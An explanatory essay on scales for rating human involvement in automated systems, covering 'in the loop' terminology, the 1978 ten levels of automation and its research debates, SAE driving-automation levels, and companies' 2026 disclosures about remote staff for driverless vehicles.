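# Graded scales for rating human involvement in automated systems

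## What is being rated, and the terms used

Researchers, engineers and regulators have built many scales for rating how much people take part in an automated system. The best known scale, from 1978, has ten levels, ranging from a person doing all the work to a machine doing all of it. Scales published in 2025 and 2026 grade AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user. These scales try to grade *human involvement*, which is anything a person does that shapes what an automated system does, whether in making it, running it or checking it.

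### The people around one loan decision

A bank that screens loan applications with software relies on people at several stages. Workers label several years of old loans as repaid or defaulted. Developers train a model on those labels and choose the score below which the software advises refusal. A loan officer reads each application and its score, then decides whether to grant the loan. A refused applicant can appeal to another employee, who reopens the case. Once a year, an auditor checks a sample of decisions for errors and discrimination.

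The labellers and developers have a *design role* because they build the system. The loan officer has an *operation role* because she works with the software as it runs. The appeal reviewer and the auditor have an *oversight role*, which covers anyone who monitors, reviews or stops a system. *Participation* is narrower than involvement and means helping to make or change the system, including having a say in its design. The loan officer is involved all day but may not participate at all. She would start to participate if the developers changed the model in response to her complaints.

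Timing matters most in the oversight role. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions, defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. It considers real-time oversight the most consequential kind because the person can still act before a decision takes effect. The EDPS counts credit approval among its examples of automated decision-making, and the bank's auditor comes in too late to act before a credit decision takes effect.

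One person can also hold two roles. The loan officer makes each decision, and her employer may expect her to catch the software's mistakes as well. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that such a person is both an actor in the process and its overseer, which creates conflicts of interest and a risk of automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output because a machine produced it. Anyone rating "the human" in this bank would have to specify which of her two roles the rating covers.

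### Graded scales and the choices behind them

A graded scale sorts things into ordered steps, or *levels*. A simple one for the loan software might run as follows:

1. The software collects the documents and the officer decides.
2. The software recommends an outcome and the officer decides.
3. The software decides unless the officer objects within a day.
4. The software decides alone.

Each level leaves less to the officer than the one before, but the step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 3 to 4. A scale whose levels have an order but no fixed distance between them is an *ordinal scale*. *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, which reproduces the psychologist S. S. Stevens's classification of scales, gives the hardness of minerals as an example. Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *On Measurement Scales*, contrasts such cases with the Celsius scale, where the distances are known. In Stevens's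 scheme, an ordinal scale supports a median, but an arithmetic mean needs equal intervals. This restriction is awkward for anyone who wants to combine the levels of several roles.

*Autonomy* is the degree to which a system acts without human involvement. A scale of autonomy is therefore a scale of human involvement in reverse, as long as both count the same people. Software at level 4 has high autonomy if only the loan officer is counted, even if developers adjust it every week.

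The designer of a scale makes four choices. The first is the *unit of rating*, the thing that receives a level. It could be the bank's software as a product, one feature of it, a task, a single decision or a group of people. Baum and Laux describe a car that waits for the driver's confirmation before it changes lanes, picks its own route around traffic unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to step in. A rater who gives the whole car one level has to use the level of one function for all three.

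The designer must then decide whose involvement counts. A scale that covers only the operation role will give the bank's software the same rating whether the developers consulted loan officers for a year or never spoke to one. Applicants tend to be left out altogether. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) remark in *Humanwashing* that people rarely apply the phrase "in the loop" to the people a decision affects.

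A scale also needs a criterion for separating one level from the next. According to Wilson and colleagues, levels of automation usually depend on sequence and initiative, meaning who makes the first suggestion and whether the machine waits for an instruction or acts unless someone halts it. Baum and Laux propose a sharper test by asking what would happen if the person did nothing. The person is a gate if no decision would result, and a switch if the decision would be made anyway and the person could only have changed or blocked it. On the four-step ladder above, the officer is a gate at level 2 and a switch at level 3.

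The last choice is the *rater*, the person or program that assigns the level. A vendor, a regulator and a loan officer see different parts of the system and have different reasons to want a high or low rating. Wilson and colleagues use the word "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for language about human involvement that presents a product as favorably as possible and omits unflattering facts.

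A finished scale can then be judged on agreement and validity. *Agreement* is the extent to which different raters give the same system the same level. *Validity* is whether a rating measures what its makers say it measures. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on the evaluation of AI agents, uses the term in this sense. Jacobs and Wallach applied the idea to computer systems in *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) sets out the components of validity in their account. A valid measure covers all the relevant aspects of the thing being measured, correlates with other measures of it, and predicts observable facts connected with it. For the loan officer, a valid rating of real influence over decisions should correlate with how often she departs from the software's advice and predict whether she catches wrongful refusals.

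Raters can agree perfectly on a rating that has little validity. Every inspector will find the loan officer's signature on the file and report that a human decides, even if she never corrects the system. The EDPS describes evidence on whether people make such corrections, from experiments by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and credit. Some participants saw recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others saw recommendations from one without that design. The researchers found no tendency to follow the fair recommendations more than the unfair ones, and participants tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

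### "In the loop" and its relatives

Engineers used the phrase "human in the loop" well before anyone sorted human involvement in automated systems into numbered levels. Anderson and Fort (2022), in *Human Where?*, traced the phrase's history after hearing developers and industrial partners use it with little care for its meaning. They searched the Internet Archive and Google Scholar by hand. The earliest exact use they found in print is in a 1958 report of the US Naval Research Laboratory, though they suspect that engineers were already saying it in the 1940s.

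The loop was a control loop, in which a sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with a target, an actuator makes a correction, and the sensor measures again. In the missile fire-control systems of the period, a person did part of this work, which was a problem. People can adapt to make up for a bad design, but because they adapt, no fixed equation describes them. In *A Design Philosophy for Man-Machine Control Systems*, Birmingham and Taylor (1954) reported that operators respond more precisely and less variably when their tasks are simpler. They concluded that designers should arrange the machinery so that "the human need act only as a simple amplifier", a part that turns a small signal into a larger copy of itself. As Anderson and Fort read the paper, Birmingham wanted mechanical parts to replace people wherever feasible. Some engineers of the time also had people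 monitor a system for safety, but Birmingham and Taylor treated that as a separate job and used the human in the loop to mean the person serving as a component of the control loop.

The phrase then spread, and its meaning varied. In 1979 it described a person who chose settings for a computer that turned graphs and tables into equations, because the computer could not yet choose them efficiently. By 1988 it described simulations in which people act in real time. Machine-learning researchers took it up in the early 1990s for a person who trains an algorithm, while a 1995 paper on military simulation used it for the person being trained by the simulation. Other writers in those years used it for any human involvement at all.

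The term "human on the loop" is newer, and its meaning has been no more consistent. Anderson and Fort's earliest example, from 2000, concerns people who explore museum objects through touch-feedback devices while the control system compensates for their unpredictable movements. In 2011 the phrase referred to someone who monitors the progress of software planning drone missions. A year later another group applied it to people who actively guide such planning software.

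Joseph Shea, who managed the Apollo programme, listed "man out of the loop" among the catchphrases of 1963. By 1988, "out of the loop" was military jargon for the complete removal of people from a control system. Under a 2018 definition for automated vehicles, however, a driver who has physical control of the car is still out of the loop if she is not monitoring the driving situation.

The EU tried to settle the vocabulary in 2019. Its High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel that advised the European Commission, presented guidelines on 8 April of that year. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) names three approaches to oversight. Anderson and Fort give the group's definitions:

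- *Human in the loop*: a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system.
- *Human on the loop*: a person can intervene in the design cycle and monitors the system in operation.
- *Human in command*: a person can oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and can decide when and how to use it.

Anderson and Fort credit the group with coining or borrowing "human in command". Borrowing is more likely, because the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), another EU advisory body, had already used the phrase. The EESC (2017) adopted an opinion on AI on 31 May of that year, and in *Artificial Intelligence*, its press release on the opinion, the rapporteur Catelijne Muller called for "a human-in-command approach to AI".

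Anderson and Fort object that the three definitions describe degrees of control from outside the system, and omit both the human component with which the history began and the person who trains an algorithm. They also doubt that engineers can build anything from the definition of "in command", since nobody can switch off a factory's AI every time it has a fault. As a remedy, they propose the IGP scale, which rates people's part in making a technology.

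Later papers still used "human-in-the-loop" in different ways despite the guidelines. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) notes that the term often refers to interactive training. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (2023) extends it to oversight mechanisms at every stage from data collection to the finished model's use. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, reserve it for systems in which the AI decides and people supply labels, knowledge or corrections. They use "AI in the loop" when a doctor decides and the software comments. Baum and Laux consider only a system's operation, not its development. For them, a human in the loop must approve a decision before it takes effect, while a human on the loop can switch the system off.

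These definitions give incompatible answers for the bank. The last column covers the case where the bank lets the software decide alone and a manager can override any decision before it takes effect.

| Definition | Data labellers | Loan officer who makes each decision | Manager who may override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning sense, 1993 | In the loop | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU expert group, 2019 | Not covered | In the loop | In the loop |
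| *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* | In the loop | In the loop | In the loop |
| Natarajan and colleagues | In the loop | The AI is in the loop | In the loop |
| Baum and Laux | Not covered | In the loop | On the loop |

The loop metaphor causes part of the confusion. Wilson and colleagues point out that someone who asks to be "kept in the loop" at work wants information and will not normally have to act, whereas a control loop exists to change what a machine does. A bank could describe its manager as "in the loop" because the manager is kept informed, and let customers assume that the manager can change what the system does. They add that a lending decision has no loop in the engineering sense, because information comes in from many sources and the outcome does not routinely go back to those sources.

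Even authors who still use the term "human-in-the-loop" apply it to several arrangements. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a route planner. The planner may offer one route for the driver to accept or refuse, offer several to choose from, or ask the driver a series of questions and use the answers to build a route or advise against the trip. The driver's influence grows from the first version to the last, but the term doesn't distinguish between them.

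Numbered levels can accommodate it, and each comes with a written description that a rater can check against the system, which is an advantage over the labels. But the order can hide a change in the kind of control a person has. Baum and Laux use the ten-level scale as an example. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. This is one step on the scale like any other, although the computer no longer needs the human's approval to act.

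## Ten levels of automation, from a 1978 report to the four-function model

The ten-level scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report that reviewed how people control undersea vehicles remotely, particularly the vehicles' mechanical arms and sensors. A teleoperator is a machine with its own sensors and motors that a person directs from a distance.

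Divers were reaching depths where their work became dangerous and costly, and nobody could yet build a robot that could do one-off seabed jobs by itself. Engineers therefore wanted a person to keep planning and deciding while a computer took over short stretches of the work. At the MIT laboratory where Sheridan and Verplank worked, T. L. Brooks was developing a control system for a mechanical arm that could take a nut off a bolt. The operator recorded the arm's positions and set a force limit. The computer then repeated the twist until the nut came free, and the operator could take over at any time by pulling the control stick. The scale supplied steps between "manual" and "automatic" for jobs like this, which neither word describes well.

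### One order, several questions

The scale is best known in the wording that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) gave it in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. The table paraphrases the ten levels and describes what changes at each step.

| Level | What happens | What changes from the level before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person decides and does everything without help | |
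| 2 | The computer offers a complete set of options | Who proposes |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few | How many options the person sees |
| 4 | The computer suggests one option | How many options the person sees |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Who acts |
| 6 | The computer acts unless the person vetoes within a limited time | Who chooses if the person does nothing |
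| 7 | The computer acts, then always tells the person | Whether the person can stop the action beforehand |
| 8 | The computer acts and tells the person only if asked | Whether the person is told |
| 9 | The computer acts and tells the person only if it decides to | Who controls the telling |
| 10 | The computer decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | Whether the person has any part |

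The right-hand column combines at least four questions: who proposes options, who chooses, who acts and whether the software tells the person what it did. Software at levels 7 and 9 may make the same decisions and take the same actions, and differ only in what it reports.

Putting these questions on a single scale causes problems when their answers fit different levels, as they can. Suppose a driverless car offers three routes and then drives the one its passenger picks. Offering a few routes puts the car at level 3, but the computer also does the driving, which first happens at level 5. The rater has to decide which fact matters more, because the scale has no rule for choosing between them.

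The number also depends on which version of the scale the rater uses. *Levels of automation*, a page on the petroleum engineering reference site PetroWiki, gives a "revised" list with eight levels. In that list, the machine performs the physical operation from level 1, and two levels replace the last four of the ten. A computer at level 8 reports on request on the ten-level scale but does everything autonomously on the eight-level list.

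### Four functions, each with its own level

Software can do a great deal before anyone chooses anything. It can collect data, filter it and turn it into a warning, and the ten levels barely register this work. In their 2000 paper, Parasuraman and colleagues therefore split a task into four functions, modelled on the stages by which people process information:

- *Information acquisition*: sensing and registering data.
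- *Information analysis*: combining the data and drawing inferences from it, such as a prediction.
- *Decision and action selection*: choosing among alternatives.
- *Action implementation*: carrying out the choice.

Each function has its own level, so a system has a profile of four levels. The original ten steps fit the third function best, because most of them concern options and choices. The levels can also change while the system runs, for instance when a designer wants the software to do more as the workload rises.

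Three versions of an imaginary aid for air traffic controllers illustrate the difference. The first merges radar data with flight plans, predicts which pairs of aircraft will come too close together, and displays three possible changes of course or height for each pair. The controller picks one and radios the pilot. The second doesn't predict, so the controller has to spot each dangerous pair herself before asking for options. The third predicts as the first does, and also sends the chosen instruction to the aircraft.

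| | Basic aid | Aid without prediction | Aid that also sends the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | High | High | High |
| Information analysis | High | Manual | High |
| Decision and action selection | Level 3 | Level 3 | Level 3 |
| Action implementation | Manual | Manual | High |
| Single rating on the ten-level scale | 3 | 3 | 3, or 5 if execution counts |

The single scale gives the first two aids the same rating because both offer a few options and leave the choice to the controller. The profile, unlike the single scale, records that they expose her to different failures. If she relies on the prediction and it misses a pair of aircraft, she may never look at them, whereas without it she would already be searching the screen.

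One drawback is that profiles cannot always be ranked. One system is clearly more automated than another if it is at least as high on every function and higher on at least one. By that rule, the order from least to most automated is the aid without prediction, the basic aid, and the one that sends instructions. But the rule cannot rank an aid that predicts conflicts without offering solutions against one that offers solutions without predicting anything, because each is higher on one function. To rank them, a rater would have to know how many steps in selection equal one step in analysis, and ordinal levels do not contain that information.

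### What a higher level predicts

The best-known prediction based on levels of automation, and so the main test of their validity, is the *lumberjack effect*, named for the idea that taller trees fall harder. More automation should improve performance and reduce workload while it works, but make performance worse when it fails. The supposed reason is that people lose *situation awareness*, their grasp of what the system is doing and will do next.

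Linda Onnasch and three colleagues tested this in a 2014 meta-analysis, which statistically combined the results of 18 studies from 1990 onwards. Each study compared at least two degrees of automation. A condition counted as more automated if it had a higher level within a function, automated a later function, or did both. None of the studies compared a high level of an early function with a low level of a later one, a pair that would have been impossible to rank. Three of the four researchers later defended the result in a reply to critics, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues), where "DOA" stands for degree of automation.

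The calculation used ranks for both the degree of automation and the outcomes. Within each study, manual work had rank 0 and each higher degree of automation had the next rank up. One author assigned these ranks and two others checked them, so the analysis did not test whether independent raters would agree. Conditions shared an outcome rank if the difference between them was not statistically significant.

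The paper then used Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings that runs from −1 to +1. Its numerator is the number of pairs of conditions on which the rankings agree minus the number on which they disagree. Its denominator is √(*a* × *b*), where *a* is the number of pairs untied on automation and *b* the number untied on the outcome. Suppose a study has three degrees of automation, performance is best under the highest, and the other two do not differ significantly, so they count as tied on performance. Two pairs agree and none disagree, three pairs are untied on automation and two on performance, so tau is 2/√(3 × 2), or about 0.82. The size of the best condition's advantage does not affect this value.

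Averaged across studies, the results were as follows.

| Outcome | Studies | Mean tau | p (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task, automation working | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Main task, after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Secondary task, automation working | 8 | +0.29 | 0.042 |
| Workload as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

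All five results have the predicted sign, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. The p-values come from one-tailed tests, which detect an effect only in the expected direction. Two-tailed tests would double them, leaving only the first result below the usual threshold of 0.05. Of the 11 studies of situation awareness, five found a loss with more automation, four found no effect and two found an improvement.

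*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) reports an experiment in which operators had higher situation awareness and lower workload when the software selected among the options. Performance was significantly worse when person and software generated the options together than when either did so alone. This is awkward for any scale that places shared work in the middle, because performance there was worse than on either side.

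The most useful finding of the meta-analysis comes from six studies that compared automation that analyses information with automation that selects an action. Their mean tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure, against +0.51 and −0.34 overall. Onnasch and her colleagues suggest that people who choose actions themselves keep a better picture of the situation and can take over more easily. They advise designers who worry about failures to leave the operator some part in choosing and carrying out actions. The advice is plausible, though at most four of the six studies measured performance after a failure. The finding also favours the four-function model over the single scale, because the step that seems to matter is between two functions.

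### The dispute over expert operators

Most of the people in these experiments were students, which was Jamieson and Skraaning's main objection in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018). Only four of the 18 studies recruited anyone else, and one of those gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. A study of airline pilots found the predicted gain in routine performance, two studies found no relation, and the military study found that routine performance fell as automation rose. Three of the four also measured situation awareness, and none found an effect.

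Jamieson and Skraaning accept that levels may yield valid predictions for simple work that students can learn in a few hours. They doubt that the results apply to a control room or a cockpit, where many automatic devices interact. They think more detailed levels would not help, because the underlying concept is probably wrong.

They also describe practitioners who tried levels and gave them up. A working group of the US Federal Aviation Administration reported in 2013 that several airlines had started with policies that defined automation as a simple hierarchy of levels. With experience, some concluded that no such hierarchy exists, because pilots switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently, in different combinations. Those airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation. In drilling, a technical group of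 the Society of Petroleum Engineers reviewed the ten levels and a later variant over five or six meetings. When its speaker asked a workshop in 2014 whether anyone found the idea useful, nobody said yes. David Kaber, whose article had prompted the exchange, had cited the car industry's levels of driving automation as evidence that the approach is useful. The experiences in aviation and drilling suggest that adoption alone is weak evidence, since people can adopt a scale and later drop it.

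Two years later, in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) reported a test in which licensed nuclear operators carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale plant simulator. The crews ran test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system manually and with three degrees of computerised support. Situation awareness rose as automation increased, the opposite of the prediction, and the expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

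Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the automation fails. In the simulator, a plant valve failed to close, but the software that helped the operators kept working. Better software might well help a crew deal with a broken valve. This objection seems decisive for the failure result, because the crews never faced a failure of the automation.

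Their other criticisms weaken the study but do not refute it. It did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between performance in routine conditions and performance when something went wrong. Its measure of situation awareness captured whether operators knew which readings were important, but an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. With only eight crews in each condition, the study might have missed a real effect on performance. The operators also reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave those answers little weight.

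The reply contains no new data from experts, however. It acknowledges that the meta-analysis lacked real operators in realistic settings, and it treats the question as open. In the earlier exchange, Wickens (2017) had argued in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others would answer some of Kaber's doubts about its use in design. Sheridan, who had helped devise the original ten levels, was less hopeful. In commentary partly reproduced in EE World's *researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he says that a science of dividing work between people and automation "may be an unachievable objective". He expected the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of experience and trial and error.

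So a system's level of automation gives some information about performance, most clearly when novices do simple tasks and everything is working. Nobody has yet shown that a control room manager can use it to predict how an experienced crew will cope when the automation breaks down.

### Missions that do not stay at one level

A Defense Science Board task force reviewed many studies of "levels of autonomy" that the US Department of Defense had paid for. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), advised the department to abandon the levels altogether.

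It argued that the levels directed designers' attention to the computer, when success depends on how the computer and its operator work together. Programme managers had treated the levels as a roadmap, with a higher level as the next goal, and ended up with machines that performed specific functions but worked poorly in unexpected situations. An unmanned aircraft may also be at more than one level at once, because it may need a person's decision for one function while it handles several others by itself. The levels implied instead that a vehicle could stay at one level for a whole mission.

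Separate levels for the four functions meet part of this criticism, but not all of it. A profile describes one moment, and the division of work may change between take-off, search and return. It also treats "the human" as one person. The task force proposed that designers look at a system in three ways:

- by the people who use it, from the operator of a vehicle or sensor, through the leader of a section, to the commander of the mission;
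- by the phase of the mission, since the computer may take on different work in each;
- by the trade-offs in the design, such as the best possible result in expected conditions against the ability to cope with unexpected ones.

This framework makes designers state who does what, and when, but it produces no number, so a buyer could not use it to rank two drones.

In *Designing by Degree*, a Dutch team working on fleets of uncrewed naval vessels tried to keep the levels but let them vary (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026). They started from an eight-level NASA scale that divides each decision into four steps (observe, orient, decide and act), which correspond closely to the four functions of the 2000 model. They built one interface for level 4, where the software proposes tasks and the operator selects one, and another for level 6. At level 6, the operator sets goals, the software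 picks and starts the tasks, and the operator can intervene only once a task has begun.

Two experts in naval operations tried both interfaces in a scenario that escalated from low urgency to an acute threat. Neither level was better in every situation, so the team designed a version that combined levels. The software gathers and interprets information largely at level 6, though operators can still see the unfiltered data, and it proposes ranked actions at level 4. It carries out routine manoeuvres by itself but needs the operator's approval for dangerous or escalatory actions. Two more experts evaluated this version, and the evaluations suggested using different levels for different steps, depending on the situation.

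Four experts are too few to establish a general preference, and the second pair judged a design that the team had built in response to the first pair. The study is more useful as an example of the task force's complaint, because any single number for these vessels would be wrong for part of every decision. Van Tuijn and colleagues also warn that, with this mixture, operators may lose track of whether they or the software is in control.

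The vessels also show that a level number or loop label conveys little without its definition. Level 5 of the ten-level scale requires the operator's approval, whereas level 5 of the NASA scale gives the operator a limited time to veto. At level 4 of the NASA scale, the software carries out its own proposal if the operator selects nothing in time. Van Tuijn and colleagues still class that operator as "in the loop", but by Baum and Laux's test she is a switch, because the software can act without her.

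### The people outside the scale

All these levels describe the operation role. In Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels, "the human" is always the person who controls an undersea machine. The four-function model divides the work more finely, but still between the operator and the computer. The Defense Science Board's list of users adds a section leader and a commander, but everyone on it uses the system on a mission.

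The scale does not account for designers' decisions. In the air traffic example, developers decide how many minutes ahead the aid predicts, what distance between aircraft counts as too close and which three manoeuvres it shows the controller. If they drop a manoeuvre that controllers often prefer, controllers lose that option, but the aid stays at level 3.

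## The driving automation levels and the remote staff of driverless taxis

Car makers and regulators describe driving software with six levels, from 0 to 5. The levels come from J3016, a document that SAE International, an association of engineers, first issued in January 2014. SAE's task force adapted a scheme from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute and added a level for full automation. SAE International wrote the current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), with the International Organization for Standardization. Like the ten levels of 1978, the driving levels concern the operation role, but they depend on which parts of driving the manufacturer gives to the software rather than on who suggests or approves an action.

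### Three definitions and five questions

The levels divide the *dynamic driving task*, which is everything a driver does in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic. It includes steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road and reacting to events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. Deciding where to go and when to leave is not part of the task.

The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions the manufacturer designed the software for, such as slow freeway traffic in fair weather, or one city district by day. The *fallback* is the response when a failure stops the software from driving reliably or when the car leaves those conditions. A person may take over and keep driving. Otherwise the person or the software has to bring the car to a stable stop, which SAE International calls a minimal risk condition.

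Five questions then determine the level:

1. Does the software control steering or speed on a sustained basis? If not, it is at Level 0.
2. Does it control both at once? If not, Level 1.
3. Does it also do all the watching and reacting? If not, Level 2.
4. Does it also perform the fallback whenever necessary? If not, Level 3.
5. Can it drive wherever a typically skilled person reasonably could? If not, Level 4. If so, Level 5.

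| Level | Name | What the person has to do while the software is on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Drive |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Either steer or control the speed, and supervise the software |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Watch the road, supervise the software and correct it at once |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Stay ready to take over after an alert or an obvious fault |
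| 4 | High driving automation | Nothing, within the operational design domain |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Nothing |

The word "sustained" in the first question excludes some familiar devices. Automatic emergency braking acts only for a moment, so a car with only this feature is at Level 0. Conventional cruise control is also at Level 0 because it holds a speed without responding to other vehicles. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car ahead, is at Level 1.

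The distinction between Levels 3 and 4 needs the most care. If software is driving a car through a freeway traffic jam and reaches a crash scene it cannot handle, at Level 3 it alerts the person in the driver's seat and keeps driving for at least several seconds, after which that person must take over. At Level 4, the car would stop safely by itself if nobody responded. Being able to do this most of the time is not enough for Level 4. Software that can pull over only where the road has a clear shoulder remains at Level 3 if it also drives on roads without one. *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (SAE International, 2021) lists a clearer boundary between Levels 3 and 4 first among the changes in the current edition.

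The fifth question is about where the software can drive, while the other four are about who does what. SAE International acknowledges that the two are independent and that it merged them into one scale for simplicity. As a result, some airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been at Level 4 for decades, while Level 3 software for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. A full description of the software therefore has to include both its level and its operational design domain.

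### Design intent as the basis of a rating

No single level fitted all three functions of Baum and Laux's car. J3016 avoids this problem because it rates each feature separately. The same car can have Level 1 cruise control, Level 2 highway assistance, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and Level 4 valet parking. The car's level at any moment is that of the feature in use.

The manufacturer rates the feature, and it also decides what the feature should do and what it expects of the user. SAE International describes the levels as "assigned, rather than measured", because no set of tests could conclusively establish them. This seems right, since an inspector could watch a car stop safely after a thousand failures and still not know whether its maker meant it to do so after every failure or only after most.

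A person's actual behaviour does not change a feature's driving automation level. A driver who ignores the road while using Level 1 cruise control still has the driver's role. A person who falls asleep at the wheel while a Level 3 feature drives is still the "fallback-ready user", SAE International's term for whoever must respond to an alert. A prototype of a Level 4 feature is at Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it constantly and sometimes takes over.

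A driving automation level describes how the work of driving is meant to be divided between the person and the system, so a record of what people did in the car cannot confirm or refute it. A prototype whose test driver intervenes ten times a day can have the same level as a finished taxi with nobody at the wheel.

### Remote advice and remote driving

The 2021 edition added terms for people who help a car from elsewhere. In *remote driving*, a person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time, or performs the fallback. In *remote assistance*, the software still does all the driving, but a person gives a driverless car information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage, so that the trip can continue. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops in front of an object that seems too large to drive over. The remote assistant sees through the car's cameras that the object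 is an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed.

In another example, a remote assistant gives the car a new path around unexpected roadworks, and so largely decides where it goes next. Someone who parks a car by holding down a button on the key fob counts as a remote driver, because she has to watch for pedestrians and release the button if one appears. The distinction depends on who performs the driving task, so a remote assistant can have more influence on the car's route than this remote driver does.

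None of the five questions is about advice. A Level 4 car must be able to reach a safe stop without help, but it may need help to finish the trip. A taxi that requested a new path at every junction would still be at Level 4 as long as it could stop safely when no answer came. If a remote employee had to perform the fallback, even occasionally, the feature would be at Level 3.

| Person | Effect on a Level 4 rating |
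|---|---|
| Passenger who chooses the destination | None |
| Remote assistant who suggests a path | None, however often |
| Remote driver who moves the car after it has stopped itself safely | None |
| Remote employee who must take over when the software reaches its limits | The feature is at Level 3 |
| Test driver who supervises a prototype | None, if the manufacturer is developing a Level 4 feature |

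J3016 also has terms for the people who dispatch, maintain and repair a driverless fleet, but their work doesn't affect the automation level either. Remote staff and safety drivers can be rated separately on the IGP scale.

### What the companies have disclosed

On 3 February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies with 14 questions about their remote staff. The next day, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate committee that some of the company's remote assistants were in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

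All seven companies replied. One of them, Aurora, runs driverless trucks. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, explains that a truck should stay safe if no assistant answers its request, for example by pulling off the freeway. The other six work on taxis and other passenger services, and their letters describe these arrangements:

| Company | Where remote staff work | How many | What they can do |
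|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | About 70 on duty at any time | Answer questions and suggest paths |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Not given | Advise, change the car's path, send commands and, as a last resort, drive |
| Zoox | Several US centres | Not given | Assess a scene and suggest a path |
| Motional | Las Vegas | Not given | Approve the car's plan or suggest another |
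| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | "Relatively small number" | Approve the car's proposals or suggest others |
| Nuro | US centres | Not given | Give limited input in unusual situations |

Waymo's letter gives the most detail. Its assistants answer requests from cars that need help rather than watching them continuously, and an exchange typically lasts seconds. Requests range from checking whether a car is clean to providing a path around an obstacle. A separate US team responds to collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that only this team could move a stopped car. The team has a tool that prompts a car stopped on a fast road to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but Waymo had never used it outside training.

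According to Waymo's figures, 70 assistants are on duty around the clock, for a total of 11,760 hours a week, and the cars drive more than 4 million miles a week. That is roughly 340 miles for each hour an assistant works, far more than a taxi driver could cover. This ratio doesn't measure how often the assistants help. If each answer takes 30 seconds, they would give one roughly every three miles of driving if they were always busy, or one every 28 miles if they were busy a tenth of the time.

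Tesla, which has run its service in Austin since June 2025, gives its operators more direct control over a car. When every other option has failed, they can drive it themselves at up to 10 mph. This is remote driving under J3016, but it would not by itself rule out Level 4. According to Tesla's letter, an operator can start driving only when the car is stationary. One of SAE International's examples is a Level 4 delivery vehicle that parks itself after a failure and returns to its depot under a remote driver's control.

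The companies use different names for similar jobs. Motional says it has no "Remote Assistance Operators" but has "Remote Vehicle Assistance" agents, who approve or suggest paths. Zoox's "TeleGuidance tacticians" monitor the fleet, but Zoox does not consider them "in the loop" until a car requests help. Under the EU expert group's 2019 definitions, monitoring a system in operation is part of being on the loop.

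Some remote staff help to make the system as well as operate it. According to Motional's letter, the paths that its agents review can become training data, which should reduce the need for help later. The letter does not mention the agents having any say in the system's design.

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that none of the seven companies would tell the senator how often its vehicles received help. Waymo said that requests per mile had fallen but gave no rate, which it considers a trade secret. Motional said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. Motional did not disclose the total number of interactions, so these shares show which problems its software has learned to handle but not whether its cars need help less often.

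Two companies also argued that the numbers would be misleading. Waymo said its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers, and May Mobility said companies have no standard way to count. The objection is partly valid, because a request, an answer and an accepted suggestion are different events. But Markey had asked separately how often sessions took place and what proportion changed the car's driving plan. The companies could have answered both questions and explained what they counted.

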